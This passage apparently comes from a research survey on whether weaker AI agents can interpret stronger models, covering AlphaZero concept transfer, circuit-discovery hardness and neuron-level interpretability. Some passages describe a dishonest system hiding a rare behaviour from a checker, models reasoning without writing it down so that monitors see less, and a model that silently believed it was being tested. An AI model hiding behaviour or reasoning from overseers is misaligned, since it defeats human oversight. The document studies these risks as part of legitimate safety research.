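The paper calls the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class of explanatory complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The paper presents both as conjectures, gives no arguments for them, and leaves the class for others to define. It also assumes that people have enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The principle might hold for people but not for a weak AI agent, which could lack concepts that any human expert has.

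An agent can fail because it lacks a concept, even if that concept isn't alien. An agent that knows no organic chemistry can look it up, but a concept that the target formed during training may not be in any textbook. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that a circuit search that starts from a proposed algorithm can't find one that nobody has proposed. The simple program in the Pando benchmark did well only because the researchers had given it the form of the rule.

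An agent may still notice that it is missing something. If its best description of a feature keeps failing on certain passages, and no revision helps, the agent can accurately report those passages as unexplained, and people could give them to a stronger investigator. The greater danger is that the agent settles on a familiar concept that is nearly right. It might never look for a better one, because the familiar concept could pass most tests.

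### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Weaker investigators have sometimes learned concepts from a stronger system. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line. They then looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that satisfied

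$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along the inferior one. Some concepts involve avoiding something, and for these they reversed the inequality. They favoured sparse directions, which use few of the activations. This is a standard optimisation problem, and a computer can solve it without being any good at chess, although AlphaZero itself had to supply the two lines of play.

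Schut and colleagues then kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn. For each concept, they used a version that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them too well. The grandmasters therefore saw a small, favourable selection of what the method had found.

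In one test position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

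Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of such puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The sample is tiny, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, but the experiment didn't include one.

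The AI students did have such a comparison, and they learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student could match AlphaZero's choices on new examples as well as a version that had trained through self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 more steps. A weaker AI system can learn a stronger one's concept with fairly little training once somebody has found suitable examples, but this trains the investigator to copy the model it is supposed to investigate.

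It is less clear that anyone could explain the concepts. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and that it may not be obvious what two examples of the same concept have in common. The grandmasters learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but an interpretability agent usually has to report its findings in words. It might learn to predict a stronger target well and still be unable to explain to people what it has learned. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and an agent much further below its target might learn nothing from such examples.

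### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even an agent with all the right concepts may have to search a vast number of possible circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how the difficulty of this search grows with network size in multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of the transformers behind today's language models.

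In one version of the problem, the investigator has a network $M$, a single input $x$ and a size limit $u$. The task is to find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the network when it runs alone:

$$\text{find } C \text{ with } |C| \leq u \text{ such that } C(x) = M(x)$$

Even a network of 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$, so trying them all is infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is still hard for shallow networks. No fast method always gets close to the smallest circuit either, under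 any of the definitions of "close" that Adolfi and colleagues tried.

These results concern the problem itself, so in the worst case even a brilliant investigator would have no fast method. They therefore don't favour a stronger investigator. They do matter for the argument for a fixed threshold, which assumes the investigator has enough time, because the time needed could be longer than the age of the universe.

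However, these hardness results show only that some networks are hard to analyse, and trained networks may not be among them. Satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, are also NP-complete, yet programs that solve them often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that investigators could translate the single-input problem into a satisfiability problem and use the same programs. Still, they doubt that trained networks are generally easy, because existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. This evidence is suggestive, but the methods could also disagree because a model contains several circuits for the same behaviour.

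The search becomes easy if the investigator accepts a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the model's output on the input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to the circuit, but may also contain unnecessary neurons. To find one, an investigator can start with the whole network and remove one neuron at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that last removal is quasi-minimal, and the last neuron removed is the essential one. For a network of 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 removals. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods, which remove components similarly, give interesting results because they find quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why the circuits those methods find often include unnecessary parts.

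Practical methods also keep getting more efficient. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of locations it examines in the model. Examining ten times as many locations would take about a hundred times as much computation, which is practical for many purposes. Like any polynomial-time method, CircuitLasso probably can't find the smallest circuit in every case. But a weak agent could run it as well as a strong one, because it is an ordinary algorithm. The agent would then have to work out what the circuit does.

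### Checking a circuit

An agent can check a proposed circuit on one input just by running the circuit and the full model and comparing their outputs. A weak agent could therefore let a stronger system search for circuits and only check the ones it finds.

This works much less well when the circuit is supposed to match the model on every input:

$$\text{find } C \text{ with } |C| \leq u \text{ such that } C(x) = M(x) \text{ for all } x$$

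Even a correct answer may be hard to verify when the circuit must match the network on every input. A single input on which their outputs differ refutes the circuit, but a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about $10^{30}$ possible input combinations, too many to test. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem belongs to a harder class than the single-input version, one that investigators can't translate efficiently into satisfiability problems. They think this partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a chosen set of inputs and then fail on others.

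Random tests can still show that the circuit is rarely wrong. If the circuit matches the model on 3,000 random inputs, the agent can be about 95% confident that the circuit fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. That is good enough for many ordinary behaviours, but not for a hidden behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. A dishonest system could propose a circuit that works on the usual test inputs but leaves out the neurons behind such a behaviour. The checking agent should therefore choose its own inputs, and for rare behaviours it needs some idea of which inputs might trigger them.

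A circuit can also pass a test that doesn't measure what researchers want to know. They usually want a circuit to be faithful (it behaves like the model), complete (it includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimal (it includes nothing else). *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examines the formal versions of these tests from the paper that described GPT-2 Small's mechanism for the Mary and John sentences. It reports that a circuit can pass all three tests and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes them. Some incomplete circuits became complete when components were removed. A weak agent could therefore apply these tests correctly and still not know which circuit was the right explanation.

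## Does a model get harder to interpret as it grows?

A larger model could be harder to interpret for four reasons. It could have more parts, each part could be harder to describe, the parts could combine in more complicated ways, and the model could write down less of its reasoning. These needn't change together. Researchers have usually measured only one at a time, but the best-known early result mixed several of them.

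### OpenAI's 2023 result

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and repeated the procedure with models of other sizes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the descriptions' simulation scores fell sharply as the target model grew and rose only slowly as the explainer model grew. Even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

Taken at face value, this is discouraging for weak agents. If a larger target reduces the quality of explanations more than a larger explainer improves it, then even an explainer that grows along with its target will fall behind, and a weak agent is already behind at the start.

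But a low score can also mean that the neuron was the wrong thing to describe. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short description will fit it, however capable the explainer. Bills and colleagues therefore searched for directions in the activations that would be easier to describe. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and had the simulator predict its activations from the description. They held those predictions fixed and adjusted the direction until its real activations matched them better. They then repeated the process with a new description.

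In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the layer's neurons, which averaged 0.147. The choice of direction alone therefore made a very large difference, and the neurons' low scores don't show that GPT-4 was too weak to understand the layer.

However, the search selects directions because they are easy to describe, and such a direction might play no role in what the model does. The choice of units probably explains much of why the scores were low, but how much it contributed to their fall as models grew is unknown, because the comparison covers a single layer. To attribute the fall to the use of neurons, someone would have to run the same search on models of several sizes and find that the scores of the optimised directions held steady.

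OpenAI also reported that scores improved when it trained the target model with different activation functions, the simple functions that neurons apply to their inputs. Developers can choose these functions at any model size, which suggests that size wasn't the only factor affecting the scores.

LIME, an older method, produces a different kind of explanation, which got no worse with model size. It varies the words in an input to estimate which of them mattered most to a model's decision. The procedure is fixed, so the result doesn't depend on the investigator's ability. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) applied it to four models with 22 to 304 million parameters, then deleted the words LIME had picked out and measured how far the probability of the model's answer dropped. On commonsense questions, the drop averaged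 0.304 for the smallest model and 0.391 for the largest, and the largest model also had the biggest drop on the two other datasets. LIME was therefore at least as good at finding the words that mattered in the larger models, although the drop may be bigger simply because a more confident model starts from a higher probability. The overlap between LIME's words and those that people had highlighted barely changed with size. All four models are tiny by current standards, and a list of important words explains much less than a description of a mechanism.

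### Features in larger models

After 2023, many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying the features that sparse autoencoders extract. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the much larger Llama 3.1 70B to write and score descriptions of the features. For Gemma, the autoencoder with the most features scored higher than the smaller autoencoders and the model's own neurons. For both models, features scored higher when the autoencoder worked on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

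A larger explainer helped only up to a point. Descriptions by Claude and Llama 70B scored about the same. This fits the idea of a fixed threshold, but both explainers were stronger than their targets, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly scores would drop if the explainer were weaker than its target.

An autoencoder with room for more features often splits a general feature into several narrow ones, such as replacing "dogs" with a feature for each breed. Narrow features are easier to describe accurately, but there are more of them to describe, and someone has to work out how they are related. The number of descriptions needed and the difficulty of each therefore depend on the units an investigator chooses, as well as on the model.

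Autoencoders also left part of the model unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems: splitting, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild and nobody can interpret, and absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might fail to activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. A sensible description of the general feature would then be wrong about "short" for no visible reason.

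High feature scores also need caution, because they may partly reflect patterns in the text rather than what the model has learned. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, can produce features that score surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model.

### Circuits from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

Researchers can know a model's parts without knowing how they work together. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the Mary and John sentences and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

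Larger models generally had larger circuits, but the algorithm stayed much the same. For example, across the range of sizes, the researchers found attention heads that find the correct name in the Mary and John sentences and copy it to the output. During training, some heads stopped doing a job and others took it over without changing the algorithm. A weak agent could therefore work out a circuit in a small model that may be weaker than the agent itself, and treat the result as a hypothesis about a larger model from the same family.

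That only works for abilities the small model has. Tigges and Hanna's team chose tasks that even small models could learn, and every model except the smallest eventually performed about equally well. They also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Smaller versions lacked this ability. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters did so 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The 7-billion version got 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it seemed to have some of the knowledge but not the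 ability to turn it into a letter.

The existing tools worked on the larger model. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, which makes 5,200 components. Of these, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the answer. The 45 included heads that Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, such a head attends to the letter of the correct answer and copies it to the output.

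Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to work out how these heads recognise the right letter. On ordinary questions, the heads seemed to use a feature for position in a list, such as "third item". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this feature explained only part of the heads' behaviour. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They didn't examine how Chinchilla knows the answer, which is probably the larger part of the problem.

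Explanations of small models can also work on the usual inputs and fail on others. The published account of a component in Pythia-160M had this weakness, and that model is more than 400 times smaller than Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that small models fail at multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in training data, so the task may not be inherently difficult.

Larger models may be better organised in one respect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Some of these circuits serve one language and others work across languages, and the shared circuits were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. An investigator who understands a shared circuit doesn't have to repeat the work for French and Chinese, though the description has to be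 more abstract.

People carried out all three of these circuit studies. The studies show that the tools can find circuits in larger models, but they don't test whether an agent weaker than the target could interpret those circuits.

### The return to neurons

The case against analyzing models by their neurons has weakened considerably since 2023. Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of each multi-layer perceptron, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed most of the remaining size gap. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how the model chooses between verb forms such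 as "is" and "are". On questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps. Since neurons are the model's own units, this approach has no autoencoder error to explain.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the strongest claim about size, that most neurons are legible in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's 2023 neuron project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

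According to Cammarata, many neurons look incoherent because during training they add new patterns that build on earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An agent that saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixes unrelated things. With saved copies of the model from earlier in training, the agent could watch the connection form. This would take more computing power but not much more ability.

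The most direct evidence about size comes from image recognition. Cammarata changed the design of an older network, InceptionV1, and trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. All were broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If language models grow in the same way, a larger model has more parts, but each is about as simple as the parts of a smaller model.

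But an agent would need to know more to name them, since someone who can recognise a car may not be able to tell two models of car apart. An agent much smaller than its target would probably have to look many of them up.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the count includes. Cammarata reports similar results for very large models, such as Kimi K3, but gives far less detail about them than about Qwen3-32B.

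*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the idea more formally on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks, called experts, on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%.

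They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons by experimenting on them. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, and an over-broad description can pass it. A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. Removing the neuron damages the model, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that any simulation could have undone. The descriptions therefore captured much of what the model uses, although some neurons had several unrelated functions.

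*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the Bible. The connection is clearer from the neuron's effect on the output, because it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. The program is John the Ripper, and the Bible passage is about John the Evangelist. An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

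In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Some of the poor neuron descriptions from 2023 may therefore have come from looking only at the neurons' inputs, and an agent doesn't have to be more capable to look at their outputs as well.

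*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons in practical work on open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The similarity search is encouraging for weak agents because it suggests that some of the work of finding useful neurons takes very little capability.

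OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* challenges this picture, describing ordinary networks as tangled, with each neuron connected to thousands of others and most seeming to perform many functions. OpenAI instead trains models with far fewer connections. The neuron studies partly answer this objection, because a neuron with many inputs may still have one function, but they reveal less about how large numbers of such neurons produce a complicated decision. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the results to carry over.

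### How many neurons does a model use at once?

Even if neurons are legible, a larger model might use more of them for each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many neurons must stay on for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. The method only requires switching off neurons and measuring the loss, so no investigator was involved.

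| Model family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the total number of neurons grew so much that the number needed still rose. In every model family, the number needed rose more slowly than the parameter count.

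The study also qualifies the Goodfire result. The 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, a block that runs on every token. With this block included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens among experts.

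A model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict a token in ordinary text, but only 200 of them decide between "is" and "are". An investigator usually wants to explain one behaviour, so the smaller number is usually more relevant. The larger number is still a reason for caution about any plan to explain the whole model.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A weak agent can benefit from this more than a strong one, because following a written solution is usually easier than finding one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that monitoring this text could reveal when a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that the ability to monitor the text may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

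A model's written reasoning was never a complete record of how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a medical case, came up with possible diagnoses and used them to choose its next questions without writing any of this down. Newer models can do much more of their reasoning this way. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

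These comparisons are between generations of models, so differences in training may matter as much as size. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning most of the time, but the ability alone makes the text weaker evidence. If a model needed to write out the steps to solve a problem, those steps probably played a part in the answer. An investigator can't assume this for a model that could have solved the problem silently, or conclude that the model never considered something just because the text doesn't mention it.

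Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly and less into its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams now concentrate on specific safety problems.

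### What more computing power can make up for

Larger models have more parts, and a weak agent can handle most of this growth by spending more on compute. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At the price EleutherAI reported for its cheaper scoring tasks, scoring one description of each neuron would cost about $170, not including the cost of writing the descriptions and running the model. But the total cost rises faster than model size. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons grows 36-fold. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its parameters, each experiment also costs about 100 times as much, so running the same number of experiments per neuron would cost roughly 3,600 times as much.

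The number of possible combinations grows even faster. With 20.5 times as many neurons in use on each token, there are about 420 times as many pairs, and testing them all would take around 42,000 times as much computation. Agents can avoid most of this by using gradients to estimate the importance of every connection in a fixed number of runs, as in the Pythia study. These estimates are less accurate than direct interventions, but with more computing power, agents can run more interventions too. On simple tasks, larger models seem to use more components to carry out much the same algorithms. There is too little evidence to say whether this is also true of abilities that only the largest models have.

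The difficulty of a typical part seems to grow least, provided researchers choose suitable units and look at both what activates them and what they do. Researchers have tested this with a consistent method over a wide range of sizes only in image networks, so the conclusion is less certain for language models. The parts that remain unexplained could also matter a great deal. In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, 2–4% of poles were unexplained, and the same share of the largest Gemma 3 model would be about 53,000 to 107,000 poles. The agent might need only more examples to explain some of them, but more experiments wouldn't give it a concept it lacks.

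The loss of written reasoning is the hardest change for a weak agent to offset, and it appears to get worse as models become more capable. An agent with plenty of computing power can edit a prompt and rerun the target many times to find out what affects an answer. But this doesn't recover steps the model never wrote, which the agent would have to read from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But their tool for putting activations into words was built from copies of Opus 4.6, so it was as large as its target.

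## Can a small model be trained to read a larger one?

A small model trained only to describe another model's internals would suit a weak agent better than a tool as large as the target, because training can give a model one narrow skill without making it more capable in general. It is less clear how much of a larger model the small model could interpret.

### Small explainers that read text

OpenAI's 2023 project used GPT-4 to describe neurons. In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, fine-tuned a much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, to do the same. It used this model to describe all 458,752 neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version. On an automated score, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's and competitive with those of far larger commercial models.

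The explainer and the target were the same size, so this doesn't show that a small model can explain a larger one, but the method doesn't require equal sizes. The explainer sees only passages of text with the neuron's activations marked, and these can come from a target of any size. The explainer would still have to recognise what the passages have in common. Fine-tuning probably teaches it to write specific descriptions in the right format, but adds little knowledge of subjects such as organic chemistry.

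Transluce also trained its own simulator to score descriptions, so the whole process needs little compute. But if researchers use a small simulator's scores to choose training examples, they bias the explainer towards descriptions that a small model can apply, even when a more technical one would be more accurate.

Another drawback of reading text is that the explainer needs a set of passages to read. For a neuron or feature, these are the passages that activate it strongly. An investigator who wants to know what a model is computing at one moment in one conversation has no ready-made set, so the explainer has to read the activations themselves.

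### Explainers that read activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to do this. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before its first layer. Li and colleagues put a direction from the target's activations in the place of one of these lists, as if it were a word, and asked the explainer in plain English what it meant. They trained the explainer to reply with a description that an existing method had already produced, by minimising

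$$-\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(E \mid \Pi_\ell v, \ell)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the direction, $\ell$ is the layer it comes from, $E$ is the existing description, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability the explainer gives to that description. The projection $\Pi_\ell$ is a matrix that converts the target's activations into a form the explainer can take as input. For example, Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and Llama 3.1 70B with 8,192, so a projection between them has about 34 million entries for each layer. An explainer that is the target itself, or a close variant of it, doesn't need a projection.

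The main target was Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues trained five explainers on labelled autoencoder features: the target itself, its chat version, its predecessor Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They then tested the explainers on 1,550 new features, with GPT-4.1 mini rating how well each description matched the existing label. They also computed simulation scores for these features, for the full activations on a token, and for the difference between activations on two sentences that differ in one fact. The table gives all the scores on a scale where 100 is perfect.

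| Explainer | Match with label | Simulation, new features | Simulation, full activations | Simulation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
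| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| No explainer, label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The largest explainer did worst when its projection started from random numbers. It did much better when Li and colleagues first trained the projection to map the target's activations close to the 70-billion-parameter model's own activations on the same text. This closed 83% of the gap to the target's own score for matching labels, and 57% of the gap on full activations. Because the explainer was the same in both cases, much of its poor performance came from the projection.

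Full activations were a harder test because the explainers had trained only on features. The three closely related Llama models still did well, but Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than looking up the most similar known feature, even with the better projection.

Unrelated explainers also needed more training data. With 1,024 examples per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66%. One would expect this if Qwen spent much of its training learning to translate.

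The label-matching scores probably understate how good the explainers were, because many of the labels were poor. One feature activated on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label mentioned technical terms about computing. The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1 mini had rated at zero and found that only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer.

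### What happens when the explainer is weaker

Every explainer in the table is at least as large as the target. The paper's appendices include one slightly smaller explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, which Li and colleagues trained to read Gemma 2 9B. It scored 34.5 for matching labels, compared with 43.5 for Gemma itself. Looking up the most similar known feature scored about 33, so the smaller explainer had learned very little beyond what the lookup provides.

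The billion-parameter difference is unlikely to be the reason. Llama and Gemma come from different companies, and Llama had to learn to translate Gemma's activations as well as describe them. A fairer test would use a pre-trained projection and a smaller model from the target's own family, such as Llama 3.2 3B reading Llama 3.1 8B.

The explainer's ability does seem to matter in some cases. Gemma's chat version scored 57.1 when it read the original Gemma, nearly 14 points more than the original scored when reading itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities the chat version gained from instruction training outweighed the slight mismatch between the two models' activations.

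Two more tasks allow a comparison by capability instead of size, because Qwen3-8B is about as large as Llama 3.1 8B but newer and generally more capable. In the first task, the explainer predicts the result of activation patching. For example, the target processes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations copied from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer changes and what it becomes. In the second, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

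| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

When the weaker model explained the stronger one, it fell short of the target's own score by about 10 points on one task and 25 on the other. When the stronger model explained the weaker one, it fell short by only 7 points on each task. Both explainers were unfamiliar with their targets, so the larger gaps suggest that being weaker also lowered the explainer's score. But the comparison covers only two models, and their hints differed. Qwen's hint gave an answer, while Llama's was supposedly the answer to an earlier, unrelated question.

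### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

Li and colleagues take their results as evidence for privileged access, the idea that a model trained to explain its own internals can do so more accurately than other models. If this advantage is permanent, the best available explainer would always be a copy of the model that people are unsure about trusting, rather than a weaker agent.

However, Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. The two are different models, but they have the same design and very similar training. Having similar activations was enough, so the table of explainers doesn't show that being the same model matters.

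The other two tasks depend less on reading internals than they might seem to. In the hint task, the explainer receives only the question and the hint, with no activations, so a copy of the target can do well by working out how it would answer. In the patching task, Li and colleagues also trained explainers without the copied activations. Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than Llama's score with the activations. Most of Qwen's advantage therefore seems to come from answering questions the same way as the target. A weak agent without this advantage could often run the target with and without the hint instead of predicting its answers.

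Other researchers have looked for privileged access and not found it. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked language models about grammar and word prediction, and checked whether each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this. Another 2025 study, by Naomi Saphra, Byron Wallace and others, tested methods that put activations into words. It found that a model could pass the usual benchmarks without access to the target's activations, and that the descriptions often reflected the explainer's own knowledge. This could easily mislead a weak agent, since a small explainer might give a fluent, plausible answer that has nothing to do with the target. One check would be to give the explainer activations from an unrelated text and see whether its answer changes.

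*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists privileged access as a hypothesis. The evidence so far fits a modest version of it, in which a model has an advantage in reading its own activations because it doesn't need to translate them. If that version is right, a good way to translate a larger model's activations into a smaller model's would reduce a weak agent's disadvantage.

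### Rotating one model's activations into another's

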